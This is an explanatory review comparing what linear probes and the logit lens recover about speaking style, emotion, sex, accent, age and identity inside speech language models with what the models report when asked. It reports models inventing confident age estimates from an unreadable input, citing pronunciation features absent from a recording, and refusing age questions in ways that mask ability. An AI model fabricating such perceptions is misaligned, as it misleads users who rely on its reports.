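# Paralinguistic information in speech language models: what probes recover and what prompted answers report

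## How speech language models are questioned and how they are probed

A speech language model takes recorded speech as input and produces text, and sometimes speech as well. People use these models to transcribe or translate recordings and to hold spoken conversations. They can also ask a model whether a speaker sounds angry or calm, is whispering or laughing, or sounds old or young. The models often answer such questions badly, even when the numbers they compute while producing a reply still contain evidence for the right answer.

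In an early example, *Frozen Large Language Models Can Perceive Paralinguistic Aspects of Speech* (Kang, Jia and colleagues, 2024), researchers prompted a system built on Llama 3, Meta's language model, to identify which of 15 speaking styles a clip had. The system was right for 20.45 per cent of the clips, while a separate classifier that took its input from the same system's speech encoder was right for 80.81 per cent. That classifier was fairly elaborate, but most later studies use the simplest one that will do the job and call it a *probe*. A probe is a small classifier that learns from labelled examples to predict an attribute from a model's internal numbers, while the model itself stays fixed. The *prompted answer* is the model's response to a question in words. The *probe-prompt gap* is the difference in accuracy between the probe and the prompted answer on the same task.

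### One clip, from the waveform to the first word of the answer

*Heard but Not Heeded* (Koduru, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses Expresso, a set of recordings in which the same speakers say the same sentences in several styles. One sentence, from a weather forecast, is "Monday there's gonna be haze but Tuesday look for thunderstorms". *Qwen2-Audio Technical Report* (Chu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes how Qwen2-Audio, an Alibaba model whose dimensions are public, would first process the whispered version. The software resamples the recording to 16,000 numbers a second, which would give 64,000 numbers if the whisper lasted four seconds. It then slides a 25-millisecond window along these numbers in 10-millisecond steps and measures the energy in each of 128 frequency bands at each step. The result, a mel-spectrogram, would have about 400 columns. The whisper is easy to spot in the mel-spectrogram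 because the vocal folds do not vibrate, so the regular stack of harmonics that a voiced vowel produces is missing.

The next component is the *audio encoder*. *Whisper-AuT* (2026) reports that Qwen2-Audio's encoder started out as the encoder of Whisper-large-v3, an OpenAI speech recogniser with 32 layers and 1,280 numbers per vector. An initial convolution halves the time resolution, which leaves 200 vectors for the clip. Each layer then recomputes every vector using all the others, both earlier and later in time. A *hidden state* is the vector a model has computed at one layer for one position in its input. The clip has 200 hidden states after the first layer, 200 more after the second, and so on. After the last layer, a pooling step merges neighbouring vectors in pairs, leaving 100 vectors that each cover about 40 milliseconds of sound.

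The *projector* converts these vectors to the width the language model uses. In Qwen2-Audio, it is a single linear map that turns each vector of 1,280 numbers into one of 4,096. The language model, Qwen-7B, has 32 layers, a figure that *Qwen-Audio* (2023) reports for the preceding version.

In the *language-model layers*, the 100 sound vectors are in one sequence with vectors for the words of the question. Each layer adds to the vector at every position, drawing only on that position and earlier ones. If the audio comes before the question, the hidden states over the audio therefore cannot depend on the question. The last position, called the *answer position*, can draw on every position. The model multiplies the final hidden state there by the unembedding matrix to get a score for every token (a word or a piece of one) in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities,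 and the first token of the answer comes from that distribution. In a one-word answer, anything the model reports about the whisper has to pass through that final hidden state.

Koduru and colleagues tested Qwen2-Audio on this sentence in seven styles, including a whisper, and got "neutral" every time. Chroma-4B, a spoken-dialogue model that can also clone voices, also gave "neutral" for all seven. Qwen2.5-Omni, a later Alibaba model with a nearly identical encoder, gave "whispering" for the whisper and "sleepy" for the sad version.

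Later models keep the three-part design and differ mainly in how far they compress time. *Voxtral* (2025) describes an encoder that produces 50 vectors a second and an adapter (another name for the projector) that reduces them fourfold. *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* (2025) keeps the 40-millisecond frames. In *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026), the encoder produces 6.25 vectors a second, so the whispered forecast would reach the language model as 25 vectors, each covering 160 milliseconds of voice.

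### What counts as paralinguistic, and what transcription does to it

A paralinguistic attribute is a property of how something is said or who says it, rather than of the words. Koduru and colleagues list prosody (the melody, timing and loudness of speech), emotion, speaking rate and voice quality, and note that a voice also reveals identity, age, gender and accent. The boundary between paralinguistic and linguistic properties is not sharp. A rise in pitch can turn "He is on the lilo" into a question, and *Represented but Ignored* (Peng and Nuchged, 2026) classes this as linguistic prosody, separate from emotion. Emphasis on a particular word is similar. All of these can be grouped together when comparing probes with prompts, because the evidence for each is in the sound.

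A speaker's words, as well as their voice, can give evidence of emotion, which is called a lexical cue. If the recording says "I am really, really happy", a model can answer "happy" without using the voice at all. This is why many of the experiments use recordings of one sentence in several emotions or styles.

Most audio encoders in these systems were trained to transcribe speech. Whisper, for example, was trained on 680,000 hours of speech paired with text. A forecast has the same transcript whether the speaker whispers it or laughs through it, so training never rewards the network for distinguishing the two in its output, and one might expect the later layers to represent them similarly. But whispered and laughed vowels sound very different, and a recogniser that has to find the same word in both may do better if its layers represent which kind of speech it is processing.

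The evidence suggests that the encoder preserves paralinguistic information. *Joint Audio and Speech Understanding* (2023) noted that Whisper's encoder carries emotion and other such information along with the words. Koduru and colleagues trained linear probes on Whisper-large-v2, their example of a network built purely to recover text. In its later layers, the probes identified the correct style, out of seven, for more than 80 per cent of clips.

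In *A Large-Scale Probing Analysis of Speaker-Specific Attributes in Self-Supervised Speech Representations*, Chiu, Fung and colleagues (2025) probed 11 standalone encoders trained on unlabelled audio. Pitch and energy were mostly easiest to recover in the early layers, and tempo in the later ones. The speaker's identity tended to become harder to recover with depth, although in some of the large models it became easier again near the end. Emotion was nearly as easy to recover in one layer as in another. *What Do Speech Foundation Models Not Learn About Speech?* (2024) applied layer-by-layer probing to a full speech language model, Qwen2-Audio, for attributes including accent, emotion, sarcasm and stress. In the first language-model layers, the scores vary far more between attributes than between layers.

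What happens after the encoder depends on another round of training. Chu and colleagues train Qwen2-Audio to maximise the probability of the next text token, given the audio $a$ and the text so far:

$$P_\theta\big(x_t \mid x_{<t},\ \mathrm{Encoder}_\phi(a)\big)$$

Tone of voice affects this quantity only where the target text depends on it, which a transcript does not. Kang and colleagues' training discouraged the use of tone more directly, because they first trained the encoder so that the language model's reply to a spoken prompt would match its reply to the written transcript. More training of this kind, on expressive speech, lowered the prompted accuracy from 20.45 to 13.89 per cent. When they instead used target replies that took the speaker's emotion into account, and added style naming as a task, it rose to 81.51 per cent. They changed only the speech encoder, not the language model's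 weights. A separate classifier had already reached 80.81 per cent on the original encoder, so the low prompted accuracy in that system was probably due more to the form in which the language model received the style information than to its absence.

### Asking in words

The simplest prompt is a forced choice, such as "Does the speaker sound happy or sad? Answer in one word:". Peng and Nuchged use prompts like this to distinguish between two classes. Models can favour whichever option comes first, or one particular phrasing, so to distinguish questions from statements they use three phrasings, each with both orders of the options, and take the majority answer of the six. For four emotions, they use three prompts that require a one-word answer and four multiple-choice prompts that rotate the emotions so that each appears once at each letter from A to D.

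Researchers then have to score the reply. Peng and Nuchged match one-word replies against lists of synonyms, look for the first free-standing letter in multiple-choice replies, and count a reply that fits no class as wrong. This is reasonable, but a model can lose marks for how it phrases an answer. *AudioLens* (Yang, Ho and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by starting the model's turn with "The speaker's emotion is" and comparing the probabilities of the permitted labels as the next token. The most probable label counts as the answer, even if the model would have written something else without that opening. Researchers can also use the scores behind those probabilities, called option scores, to divide the probe-prompt gap into parts.

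Free description is more demanding for a model than choosing from a short list of options. Koduru and colleagues ask what the person is saying, request a brief description of the tone with a few examples, and label each reply by the first keyword that matches. "Cheerful" maps to happy, "calm" to neutral, and "drowsy" to sleepy, so "a calm whisper" would be labeled neutral. Because the prompt also asks for the content, a reply that repeats the words "Happy reading!" contains a keyword however the speaker sounded. Qwen2.5-Omni's "sleepy" for the sad forecast counts as an error, though Koduru and colleagues think the model perceived the voice correctly and used the wrong word, since sad speech is slow and low in energy. Such scoring can understate a model's sensitivity to the voice, but the open format tests whether the model brings up the tone in something like ordinary use.

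### Training a probe

Suppose the attribute is one of Expresso's seven styles. The researcher plays every clip to the model, stores the hidden states at one layer, and averages them over time. If the clip has $T$ frames with hidden states $h_1, \dots, h_T$, the average is

$$\bar h = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t .$$

Averaging the hidden states across frames gives every clip a vector of the same length. The average has to leave out the padding, because Whisper extends every short recording to 30 seconds, and most of the frames for a four-second clip are padding. Averaging also discards the order of the frames, so a laugh in the middle of a sentence slightly shifts the whole vector. This loses less information than it seems to, because each hidden state already contains some information about its neighbours.

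The usual probe is logistic regression in its version for several classes. It gives each style $k$ a weight vector $w_k$ and a constant $b_k$, and computes

$$p(k \mid \bar h) = \frac{\exp(w_k \cdot \bar h + b_k)}{\sum_j \exp(w_j \cdot \bar h + b_j)} .$$

Training adjusts the probe's weights to give the true style a high probability, usually with a penalty on large weights. A probe for seven styles on Qwen2-Audio's language-model layers has 7 × 4,096 + 7 = 28,679 parameters. With 4,096 numbers per clip and a thousand clips, for example, a linear classifier can fit practically any assignment of labels, even a random one. The probe must therefore be tested on clips kept out of training, because its accuracy on the training clips is uninformative.

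The researcher repeats this for each layer and plots accuracy against depth. Many papers report the peak accuracy. If the same held-out clips are used both to choose the layer and to measure its accuracy, the reported figure is a little too high, because the highest of 32 noisy scores, one per layer, is high partly by chance. Choosing the layer on a separate set of clips removes this bias.

The position a probe reads from matters as much as the layer. Koduru and colleagues average over the audio positions only. A probe there can succeed even if no information about style reaches the answer position, where the model forms its reply. Peng and Nuchged average the states in the encoder and at the projector, but in the language model they use the state at the answer position, which is much closer to the prompted answer.

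### The logit lens

A *readout* is any procedure that turns hidden states into a verdict about an attribute. The model's own output step is one and a probe is another. A third, the *logit lens*, applies the output step to a layer for which nobody designed it. Take the hidden state $h^\ell$ at layer $\ell$ and multiply it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$ as though it were the last:

$$p^\ell = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\, h^\ell)$$

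The logit lens gives a probability for every token at an intermediate layer of the network. It can work because each layer adds to a running total, so intermediate states often encode information in roughly the same way as the final one. The lens needs no labelled examples and has no weights of its own to train, so it cannot memorise examples. Probes can overstate what a model encodes, but the lens can understate it because it finds only what already lines up with the model's vocabulary. In the early layers of some text models, it produces nonsense even though the information is there. It also cannot be applied to the audio encoder, where the vectors have a different length and no vocabulary.

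Yang and colleagues applied the method to speech. For each layer, they computed the share of clips for which the correct label had the highest probability among the permitted ones. At the last layer, this share equals the model's accuracy by definition. For clips that the model got wrong, the share peaked at certain layers and then fell sharply, and they concluded that later layers can degrade information held in earlier ones. Part of this fall results from selecting only clips with wrong final answers, because the share at the last layer must then be zero, while even a layer that guessed at random would score higher. The more informative measure is how far the share at the middle layers rises above chance.

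### What a probe score needs beside it

In *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, Belinkov (2021) imagines a probe that scores 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low, which can't be judged without a comparison.

Accuracy should at least be compared with chance, which is 14.3 per cent for seven equally common styles. When classes are unequal, it has to be compared with the accuracy of always guessing the most common one, and this can completely change how good a result looks. The probes of Chiu and colleagues reached peak test accuracies of 89 to 95.5 per cent on emotion, but 84 per cent of their material comes from two collections of ordinary read speech, all labelled "neutral". If the test set has a similar mix, a probe that always predicts "neutral" would be right about 84 per cent of the time. This may partly explain why their emotion curve is flat.

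A second worry is that a probe with enough capacity may learn the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested for this in text models, using probes that labelled each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For comparison, they created a *control task* in which every word in the vocabulary had a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can succeed on this task only by memorising each word's label. They call the difference between the real score and the control score *selectivity*. A linear probe scored 97.2 on the real task and 71.2 on the control, while a probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8. The two probes were about equally accurate on the real task, but the second could have got nearly all of its score by memorising.

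Belinkov points out that this idea suits single words better than whole sentences, and a clip's emotion belongs to the whole clip. Speech studies tend instead to shuffle the labels among all the clips, retrain the probe and check that its score collapses. Peng and Nuchged did this, and the recoverable information fell to about zero. This test is weaker than it looks, because random labels on the training clips can't help a probe predict the labels of new clips, so almost any probe would fail. The collapse does rule out leaks, such as the same recording appearing in both the training and test sets.

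An untrained network is a more demanding baseline. Researchers give the encoder random weights, keep everything else the same, and train the same probe on the result. With four balanced emotions, where chance is 25 per cent, Peng and Nuchged typically got between 38 and 60 per cent from such networks, because random layers preserve much of the structure of sound. For Phi-4-multimodal, a Microsoft model, the probe at the projector got 42 per cent on VESUS, a collection in which actors read neutral phrases in different emotions. This is well above chance but no better than the random network. A probe on the first layer of the trained encoder is a similar baseline. In the four models that Koduru and colleagues examined, it got 47 to 55 per cent on the seven styles, so the deeper layers can be credited only with improvement beyond that.

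If the same speaker appears in both the training and test data, the probe can learn how that person sounds when sad. Researchers guard against this with speaker-disjoint evaluation. They leave out all clips of one speaker or group of speakers, train on the rest, test on the clips left out, and repeat until every speaker has been left out once. Koduru and colleagues have four speakers, so they run four rounds. Peng and Nuchged divide the 91 actors in CREMA-D, an emotion corpus, into ten groups.

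Researchers disagree about whether the probe should be linear. Belinkov cites the view that the most powerful probe gives the best estimate of how much information a layer holds. Hewitt and Liang's figures show the drawback of using a more powerful probe. A linear probe also suits a comparison with prompted answers because the model's own output step is linear, so the two work under a similar restriction. The choice may make little difference when probing for speaking style. At 19 layers, Koduru and colleagues also tried a probe with a hidden layer, and it scored between 4.1 points worse and 0.4 points better than the linear one.

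### A probe that measures the microphone

Here is an invented case. Ten actors each record 20 happy and 20 sad clips of the same sentences. They did the sad ones in a second session, with the microphone further away, so the happy clips sit at 66 decibels and the sad ones at 60. Suppose that one number in the hidden state, $v$, follows the volume. A probe needs only this number:

$$p(\text{sad}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(126 - 2v))}$$

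At 60 decibels it gives 0.998 and at 66 decibels 0.002. It gets every held-out clip right and contains nothing about emotion.

Most of the checks do not detect this confound with loudness. The probe is linear, the sentences are matched so that the words do not reveal the label, and shuffling the labels lowers the score to about 50 per cent, which is chance. Leaving out one actor at a time does not help, because the held-out actor also moved the microphone. That check would detect the fault only if the levels varied from actor to actor and the probe had learned each actor's pattern. Testing a random network would probably reveal the fault, since loudness survives random layers and the untrained network would score nearly as high as the trained one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, takes high selectivity against random labels as a sign that the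 representation genuinely encodes the property in question. This probe would meet that standard despite the confound, with a selectivity of about 50 points.

A control aimed at the suspected confound works. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses one on text models to check whether a probe merely detects how far along a chain of reasoning a hidden state comes from. One of its controls shuffles the true labels only among states at the same position, so the control probe keeps any advantage that position alone gives. The equivalent here is to shuffle the labels within each volume. Because all the quiet clips are sad, the shuffling changes nothing, the control probe also scores 100 per cent, and selectivity is zero. Another remedy is to play all the clips at equal volume, which reduces the probe's accuracy to 50 per cent. In real recordings,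 however, sad people do often speak more quietly, so equalising the volume removes a genuine cue along with the spurious one.

If the model answers "neutral" to every prompt about these clips, the gap between probe and prompt is as wide as it can be, even though the probe has detected only where the microphone stood. In the "sleepy" forecast, the error was on the prompt side, because the scoring rule gave no credit for near misses. Clean recordings and fair scoring would remove both errors, but a difficulty that Belinkov stresses would remain. The probe is trained separately from the model, on labels the model never had, and its success does not show that the model uses what the probe found. When the probe succeeds and the prompt fails, it is therefore unclear which result tells us about the model.

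## The speaker's sex, accent, age and identity

Speech datasets usually list each speaker's identity and sex, and sometimes their age or home region. These labels are more reliable than emotion labels, which depend on a listener's judgement or on what an actor was told to portray. Most researchers refer to sex as gender, but they test whether the dataset lists the speaker as male or female.

Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2025) made an early comparison of this kind in *Beyond Transcription*. They trained a linear probe on each layer of the Whisper-large-v3 encoder with 2,000 clips from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings, and tested it on 500 others. The probe identified the speaker's sex correctly for 55.5 per cent of the clips at the encoder's input and for 94.6 per cent at layer 25 of 32. When they asked Qwen2-Audio, whose encoder comes from Whisper, for the speaker's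 sex, it answered correctly 87.8 per cent of the time. They concluded that the model encodes more information than its answers show.

The gap is only 6.8 points, and the design favours the probe. Its 94.6 per cent is the best of some 30 scores on the same test clips, and it learned from 2,000 labelled audiobook clips, while Qwen2-Audio was given only the question. Glazer and colleagues describe Qwen2-Audio's encoder as a frozen copy of Whisper's, but the model's published training objective includes the encoder's parameters, so the two encoders may differ. The comparison also cannot show where information is lost. Seven more encoder layers, a pooling step, a projector and a language model lie between layer 25 and the answer, and the information could weaken in any of them.

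For accent, Glazer and colleagues trained probes on 600 clips each of New Zealand, Welsh Valleys, South African and Indian English. They report 97.0 per cent accuracy at layer 22, on 337 test clips. But their layer-by-layer results show 79.0 per cent at layer 20 and 82.5 per cent at layer 25, and it would be strange for accuracy to rise that far in two layers and then fall back. Every accent's score in those results is an even whole number, which is what 50 test clips per accent would produce, so they probably come from a different, smaller test. About 80 per cent is the safer figure, against 25 per cent for guessing. The researchers do not mention keeping the same speakers out of the training and test clips, so the probe may partly have recognised individual voices. They did not ask Qwen2-Audio about accents, so the probe's accuracy cannot be compared with prompted answers.

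### Following the answer through the language model

Yang and colleagues instead applied the logit lens to the language-model layers of Qwen2-Audio, its predecessor Qwen-Audio, and DeSTA2, which also receives a transcript of the speech. They used 500 clips for each of four attributes: the speaker's sex, the language (eight options), the emotion (five) and, in recordings of animals, the species (nine). They read the hidden state at the last word of the prompt, the "is" in "The speaker's gender is". They define a layer's *information score*, $I^\ell$, as the share of clips for which that layer ranks the correct label above the other permitted ones.

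To estimate where a model settles an attribute, they average the layer numbers, weighting each layer by how far its score exceeds 1.2 times chance. The result is the critical layer. With $|Y|$ permitted labels, it is:

$$\ell^* = \frac{\sum_\ell s^\ell\,\ell}{\sum_\ell s^\ell}, \qquad s^\ell = \max\!\Big(0,\; I^\ell - \frac{1.2}{|Y|}\Big)$$

Because sex has only two labels, a layer counts only if it scores above 60 per cent. The critical layer for sex was between 23.9 and 25.6 in the three models, earlier than for any other attribute. Emotion came last, between 28.8 and 30.9. Yang and colleagues found that models tend to be more accurate on attributes with earlier critical layers, perhaps because more layers remain to refine the answer. The correlation is significant for DeSTA2, but for the two Qwen models it is significant only when the researchers exclude sex. Each correlation is based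 on about a dozen points.

In both Qwen models, the score for sex was high only in the middle-to-late layers and then declined. In Qwen-Audio it did not recover, and the model's final accuracy was 67.5 per cent, compared with 86.2 for Qwen2-Audio and 85.0 for DeSTA2. This decline is better evidence of a loss inside the language model than the fall in the score for wrongly answered clips, because it is based on every clip. For clips that the models answered correctly, the score generally rose with depth.

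They also prevented the last word of the prompt, and no other position, from attending to the audio. In most cases the scores dropped considerably. The word "gender", one position earlier, therefore did not hold enough information about the speaker to support the answer, and the models took that information directly from the audio positions when they answered.

To improve the model's answers, Yang and colleagues took the hidden state from the layer that scored highest on wrongly answered clips, multiplied it by a constant and added it back five layers later. They chose the layer using 100 clips and tested the change on 400 others. Accuracy rose by a relative 16.3 per cent, and choosing the layer at random did clearly worse. But they tested this only on DeSTA2's recognition of animals. Average accuracy there was 18.7 per cent, so the gain was probably about three percentage points. The 16.3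 per cent figure also comes from the constant that worked best on the test clips. It is unknown whether the same change would help a model recognise a speaker's sex.

A logit lens can pick up a preference that comes from the text of the question rather than the sound. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?*, controlled for this in Qwen3-Omni by changing only the recording and keeping the question and options identical. In the middle layers, the lens showed a preference for the correct option on 40.0 per cent of questions with the real clip, 32.2 per cent with a mismatched clip and 21.8 per cent with silence, where guessing would give 25 per cent. Yang and colleagues had no such control, but they needed it less because a fixed preference for "male" would score only 50 per cent on a balanced set. Fan and colleagues did not test sex, accent, age or identity,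 but they did test a related attribute, the speaker's role. On 27 clips where the model's results differed between the recording and its own caption of it, the lens showed the correct role for 88.9 per cent with the recording and 70.4 per cent with the caption. This is weak evidence about the voice, because a speaker's role, such as a priest's, may be clear from the words alone.

### When the speaker's identity fades

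In these models, a separate encoder processes the sound before the language model receives it. Gemma-4-12B, a Google model, has no such encoder. It cuts the waveform into 40-millisecond pieces, maps each piece to a vector of 3,840 numbers with a single linear projection, and passes the vectors directly to the 48 layers of the language model. Rahul, Shruthi and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model*, probed the base version, which was not trained to follow instructions. They used 4,620 clips from the training portion of TIMIT, in which 462 people read American English sentences aloud. They gave the model only the audio, with no question, and averaged the hidden states over each clip.

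A probe identified the speaker correctly in 99.7 per cent of the clips at layer 6, 1.6 per cent at layer 24 and 0.4 per cent at layer 48. Guessing would give 0.2 per cent. The fall is much steeper than any the logit lens showed for sex.

The 99.7 per cent result is less impressive than it looks because the task is *closed-set* identification, in which the probe recognises people whose other sentences were in its training data. Speaker-disjoint evaluation is impossible because the probe has no label for anyone absent from that data. For each person, it fits 3,840 weights to about eight clips, and it can use anything that stays the same across that person's recordings, including the distance to the microphone or a hum in the room. Shuffling the labels would not show whether it does. A harder test would be to determine whether two clips recorded on different days come from the same speaker,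 using only people absent from the training data.

The later failure is more informative because the probe fails on an easy version of the task. A more powerful probe might still find something, and Rahul and colleagues report that some of their deep-layer probes for pitch and loudness trained unreliably. But deep-layer probes are unlikely to have failed in general, since the probe for sex, trained in the same way, still worked.

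Even so, the model might be able to use the speaker's identity in an answer. When a question follows the audio, its token positions can attend to the audio positions at every layer, so they could copy the identity around layer 6 and keep it in later layers. The masking result from Yang and colleagues shows that other models do use the audio positions directly. Rahul and colleagues asked no question, so their results show in which layers the information fades at the audio positions, but not whether the model could still use it in an answer.

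They score the sex probe by macro-F1, which averages a combined measure of precision and recall across classes and is 1 for a perfect classifier. The score peaked at 0.998 at layer 8, and they report the same value for the last layer. Their summary of near-peak layers stops at layer 33, so if both figures are right, the score must fall after that layer and then recover. Pitch may help explain why sex remains recoverable in later layers than identity does. A pitch probe explained 93 per cent of the variance at layer 4 and still explained 24 per cent at layer 48, and a rough estimate of a sentence's average pitch separates men from women fairly well.

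Dialect was much harder to recover. For TIMIT's eight American dialect regions, macro-F1 peaked at 0.25 at layer 10. Rahul and colleagues compare this with 0.035 for always naming the most common region, but that baseline is low mainly because it scores zero on the other seven. Guessing evenly at random among the regions would score about 0.12, roughly half the probe's result. TIMIT's regions are broad and its sentences short, which may explain the probe's low score as much as anything about Gemma does.

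The result for sex at the last layer does not seem to carry over to other recordings. *Beyond the Transcript* (Peng, Nuchged and Yao, 2026) probed the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-4 12B using two corpora, IEMOCAP (acted conversations) and VoxCeleb (recordings of celebrities), training the probe on one and testing it on the other. At the last layer the probe scored 56.6 per cent, barely above chance. The two versions of Gemma differ, so the recordings may not fully explain the difference in results. But a probe trained and tested on TIMIT can use features that separate men from women only in TIMIT, which would not help it on a new corpus.

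Gemma's own answers were no better. They gave the correct sex of the speaker for 52.4 per cent of the IEMOCAP clips, while Qwen2.5-Omni's did so for 96.5 per cent. The accuracy of the probe for sex in Gemma peaked above that of the answers, then fell between layers 10 and 25. Comparing the answers with the peak would therefore suggest that Gemma contains information about sex that its answers don't reflect, whereas comparing them with the last layer leaves hardly any gap. Qwen2.5-Omni's result shows that poor answers about sex are not typical of speech language models.

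### How the question changes the answer

Accent is harder than sex both for models to name and for probes to recover. In *The Voice Behind the Words*, Bokkahalli Satish, Minixhofer and colleagues (2026) used voice-cloning software to produce the same questions in 12 voices, a man's and a woman's for each of six English accents: Chinese, Eastern European, Indian, Latin American, mainstream US and southern British. They asked three models to identify the speaker's accent and sex. The models named US English in 171 of 180 answers and got the accent right 19.4 per cent of the time, against 16.7 per cent for guessing.

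| Model | Accent (chance 16.7%) | Sex (chance 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| LFM2-Audio | 16.7% | 50.0% |
| OmniVinci | 16.7% | 78.3% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 25.0% | 98.3% |

These percentages are consistent with 60 answers per model. If each model did give 60 answers, all five correct answers for accents other than American came from Qwen3-Omni. The models named a non-American accent nine times and were right five times, so the default to US English may be hiding some ability to recognize accents, and correcting for it might recover part of the accuracy. Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues suggest that Qwen3-Omni encodes sex more reliably than accent. But they did not probe its hidden states, and the answers alone cannot show whether the model lacks accent information or has it but defaults to US English anyway.

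The accent may still have affected what the models wrote. When 18 people compared replies to the same question without knowing the speakers' accents, they rated replies to Eastern European and Chinese voices as significantly less helpful than replies to American ones. The models may have detected the accents they failed to name, or they may have misrecognized words in the question. LFM2-Audio, which had the largest difference in helpfulness between accents, also made far more transcription errors on the Eastern European voices than on the American ones. Each combination of accent and sex was represented by one cloned voice, so the effect could also come from the particular voices.

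The words of a recording can also suggest an accent. Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou (2026), in *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen*, tested four commercial products for live spoken conversation. They had synthetic voices with Indian, Australian, Nigerian, French and Mandarin accents read passages about Italy, Japan and the Netherlands, full of local names and foods. Human listeners chose the right accent 19 times out of 25. The researchers tested each product on each voice 15 times. OpenAI's GPT Realtime 2 named the correct accent at most once for any voice, and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 Omni Flash never did. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live was right 7 times for the Indian voice and at most twice for any other. The larger Qwen3.5 Omni Plus did better, with 13 correct answers for the Indian voice and 10 each for the Australian and French ones, but only 2 for the Nigerian voice and none for the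 Mandarin one. The products mostly named the country in the passage. GPT Realtime 2 said a man with an Australian accent was from Italy and cited features of his pronunciation that were not in the recording.

In the age test, four adult voices read monologues written for a small child to say, one beginning "Mommy, Mommy, guess what?". The products were instructed to ignore the content and judge the voice. GPT Realtime 2 still gave a child's age in all 40 runs, while Gemini gave an adult's age in 19. Gemini was the best of the four products on age, but Qwen3.5 Omni Plus was the best on accent. The scripts strongly suggest the wrong answer, and the products might do better with neutral words. VoxParadox, a benchmark that also pairs voices with conflicting words, includes similar speaker tasks.

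Bartelds and colleagues also compared what products report about tone of voice when asked directly with how they act on it. They put each product in the role of an emergency dispatcher, a bank officer or a volunteer recruiter. The caller insisted that everything was fine while crying, authorised a transfer in a frightened voice, or agreed sarcastically to help. In control calls, the same words came in a calm or sincere voice. Across all the calls, the products did what the words called for in 119 of 120 runs. Yet when asked directly whether the speaker sounded distressed, frightened or sarcastic, three of the four products distinguished the emotional clips from the controls, and Qwen3.5 Omni Plus made no errors in 120 trials. Instructing the products not to rely on words alone stopped most of the transfers authorised in a frightened voice, but kept the line open for the crying caller in only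 one of 20 runs. A product's correct answer about a voice therefore does not reliably predict whether the product will act on it.

Models' answers about a child's age can depend heavily on how the question is asked. In *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety*, Stewart, Kraus and colleagues (2026) played recordings of children aged about 5 to 11 to several models. They asked whether the speaker was over 13, whether the speaker was over 18, and how old the speaker sounded. On a set of 28 children, Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers to the open question had correlations of 0.54 to 0.65 with true age. But on scripted speech from the same children, its average error was 1.5 years, whereas answering "7" every time would have given an average error of 1.1 years. The estimates therefore contained information about which children were older, but were too poorly calibrated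 to be of much use.

The yes-or-no answers were worse. The study included no teenagers or adults, so every "yes" was wrong, and a model that always answered "no" would have had a perfect score without being able to judge age. Stewart and colleagues set 5 per cent as the highest acceptable error rate for the over-13 question, and only 3 of 12 combinations of model and recording condition met it. On spontaneous speech, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano Omni put the speaker over 13 in 39.5 per cent of its answers, but in only 8.9 per cent of its age estimates for the same clips. In 3.2 per cent of all paired answers, a model classified a child as over 18 but not over 13.

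A probe could be compared with the prompted answer to any of these questions, and the size of the gap would depend on which question was used. A probe trained to predict age in years is best compared with the open estimate. Comparing it with the answer to the over-13 question would count Nemotron's inconsistency as missing information about the voice.

Stewart and colleagues also traced some bad answers to a software fault. In their first tests, a faulty library encoded the audio twice, so Gemini received an unreadable string instead of a recording. It still gave confident age estimates for 70 of 84 clips, averaging 36.8 years, and described the resonant voices of mature adults. After they updated the library, its estimate for one seven-year-old went from 48 to 7. A probe on a model running on the researcher's own computer would not use that library, so a fault like this could create a large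 gap between the results of two models that work equally well.

### When a model declines to answer

A model may also decline to describe a speaker because its developer has trained it not to guess personal traits. Stewart and colleagues found that, on one set of children's recordings, GPT-4o Audio Preview refused 81.0 per cent of requests for an age estimate and 94.0 per cent of the over-13 questions. It refused almost nothing on another set of children's recordings, so a simple rule against guessing ages cannot explain its behaviour. Its successor, gpt-audio, refused all 924 over-13 questions. When it did respond to a request for an age estimate, it requested the clip it had already been sent. Stewart and colleagues could not rule out that the audio had failed to arrive, and they say they cannot fully separate what a model can do from what its developer allows.

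In a probe-prompt comparison, a refusal can be mistaken for missing information. Suppose a probe gets the speaker's sex right for 95 of 100 clips, while the model declines to answer for 60 and is right for 36 of the other 40. The model scores 36 per cent if refusals count as errors, which is 59 points below the probe, but 90 per cent if they are excluded, which is only 5 points below. When the audio comes before the question, the refusals cannot affect a probe on the audio positions.

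The 36 per cent would be suspicious, because guessing gives 50. A less extreme mixture would be harder to spot. A model that refused 45 per cent of the time and got 95 per cent of its other answers right would score 52 per cent, about the same as Gemma's 52.4 on IEMOCAP. Peng and colleagues score such answers by the first label in the reply and do not report refusals separately. The weak probe result at Gemma's last layer makes a real loss of information plausible there, but ruling out refusals as the explanation would require counting them. Refusal is a poor explanation for the accent results of Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues, because the three models did name an accent, nearly always the same one.

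*HearSay Benchmark* (2026) scores refusals and accuracy separately to address this problem. Its prompt tells the model to act as a forensic voice profiler and give its best guess at traits such as age, accent and weight. A second model marks whether the reply is a refusal on grounds of privacy or safety and, if not, whether it is correct. But the scoring instructions give "I cannot determine" as an example of a refusal, and a model that had no information about the speaker could honestly reply in the same words. Comparing option scores, as Yang and colleagues did, avoids the written refusal and may show whether the model still scores the correct label above the others. This is not conclusive either, because training a model to decline could also change those scores.

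## Speaking style traced through four models

Asking how someone is speaking is less personal than asking who they are, so refusals are less likely to distort the answers. Koduru and colleagues, who tested the whispered weather forecast, probed the layers of four models for speaking style and asked three of them to describe the speaker's tone. The fourth, Whisper-large-v2, has no language model to question, so it served only as a baseline for the probes.

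### Seven readings of each sentence

The recordings come from *EXPRESSO* (Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues, 2023). Four speakers of North American English each read their sentences in a studio in seven styles: confused, default, enunciated, happy, laughing, sad and whisper. Each label names the style the speaker was told to use, not the style a listener heard.

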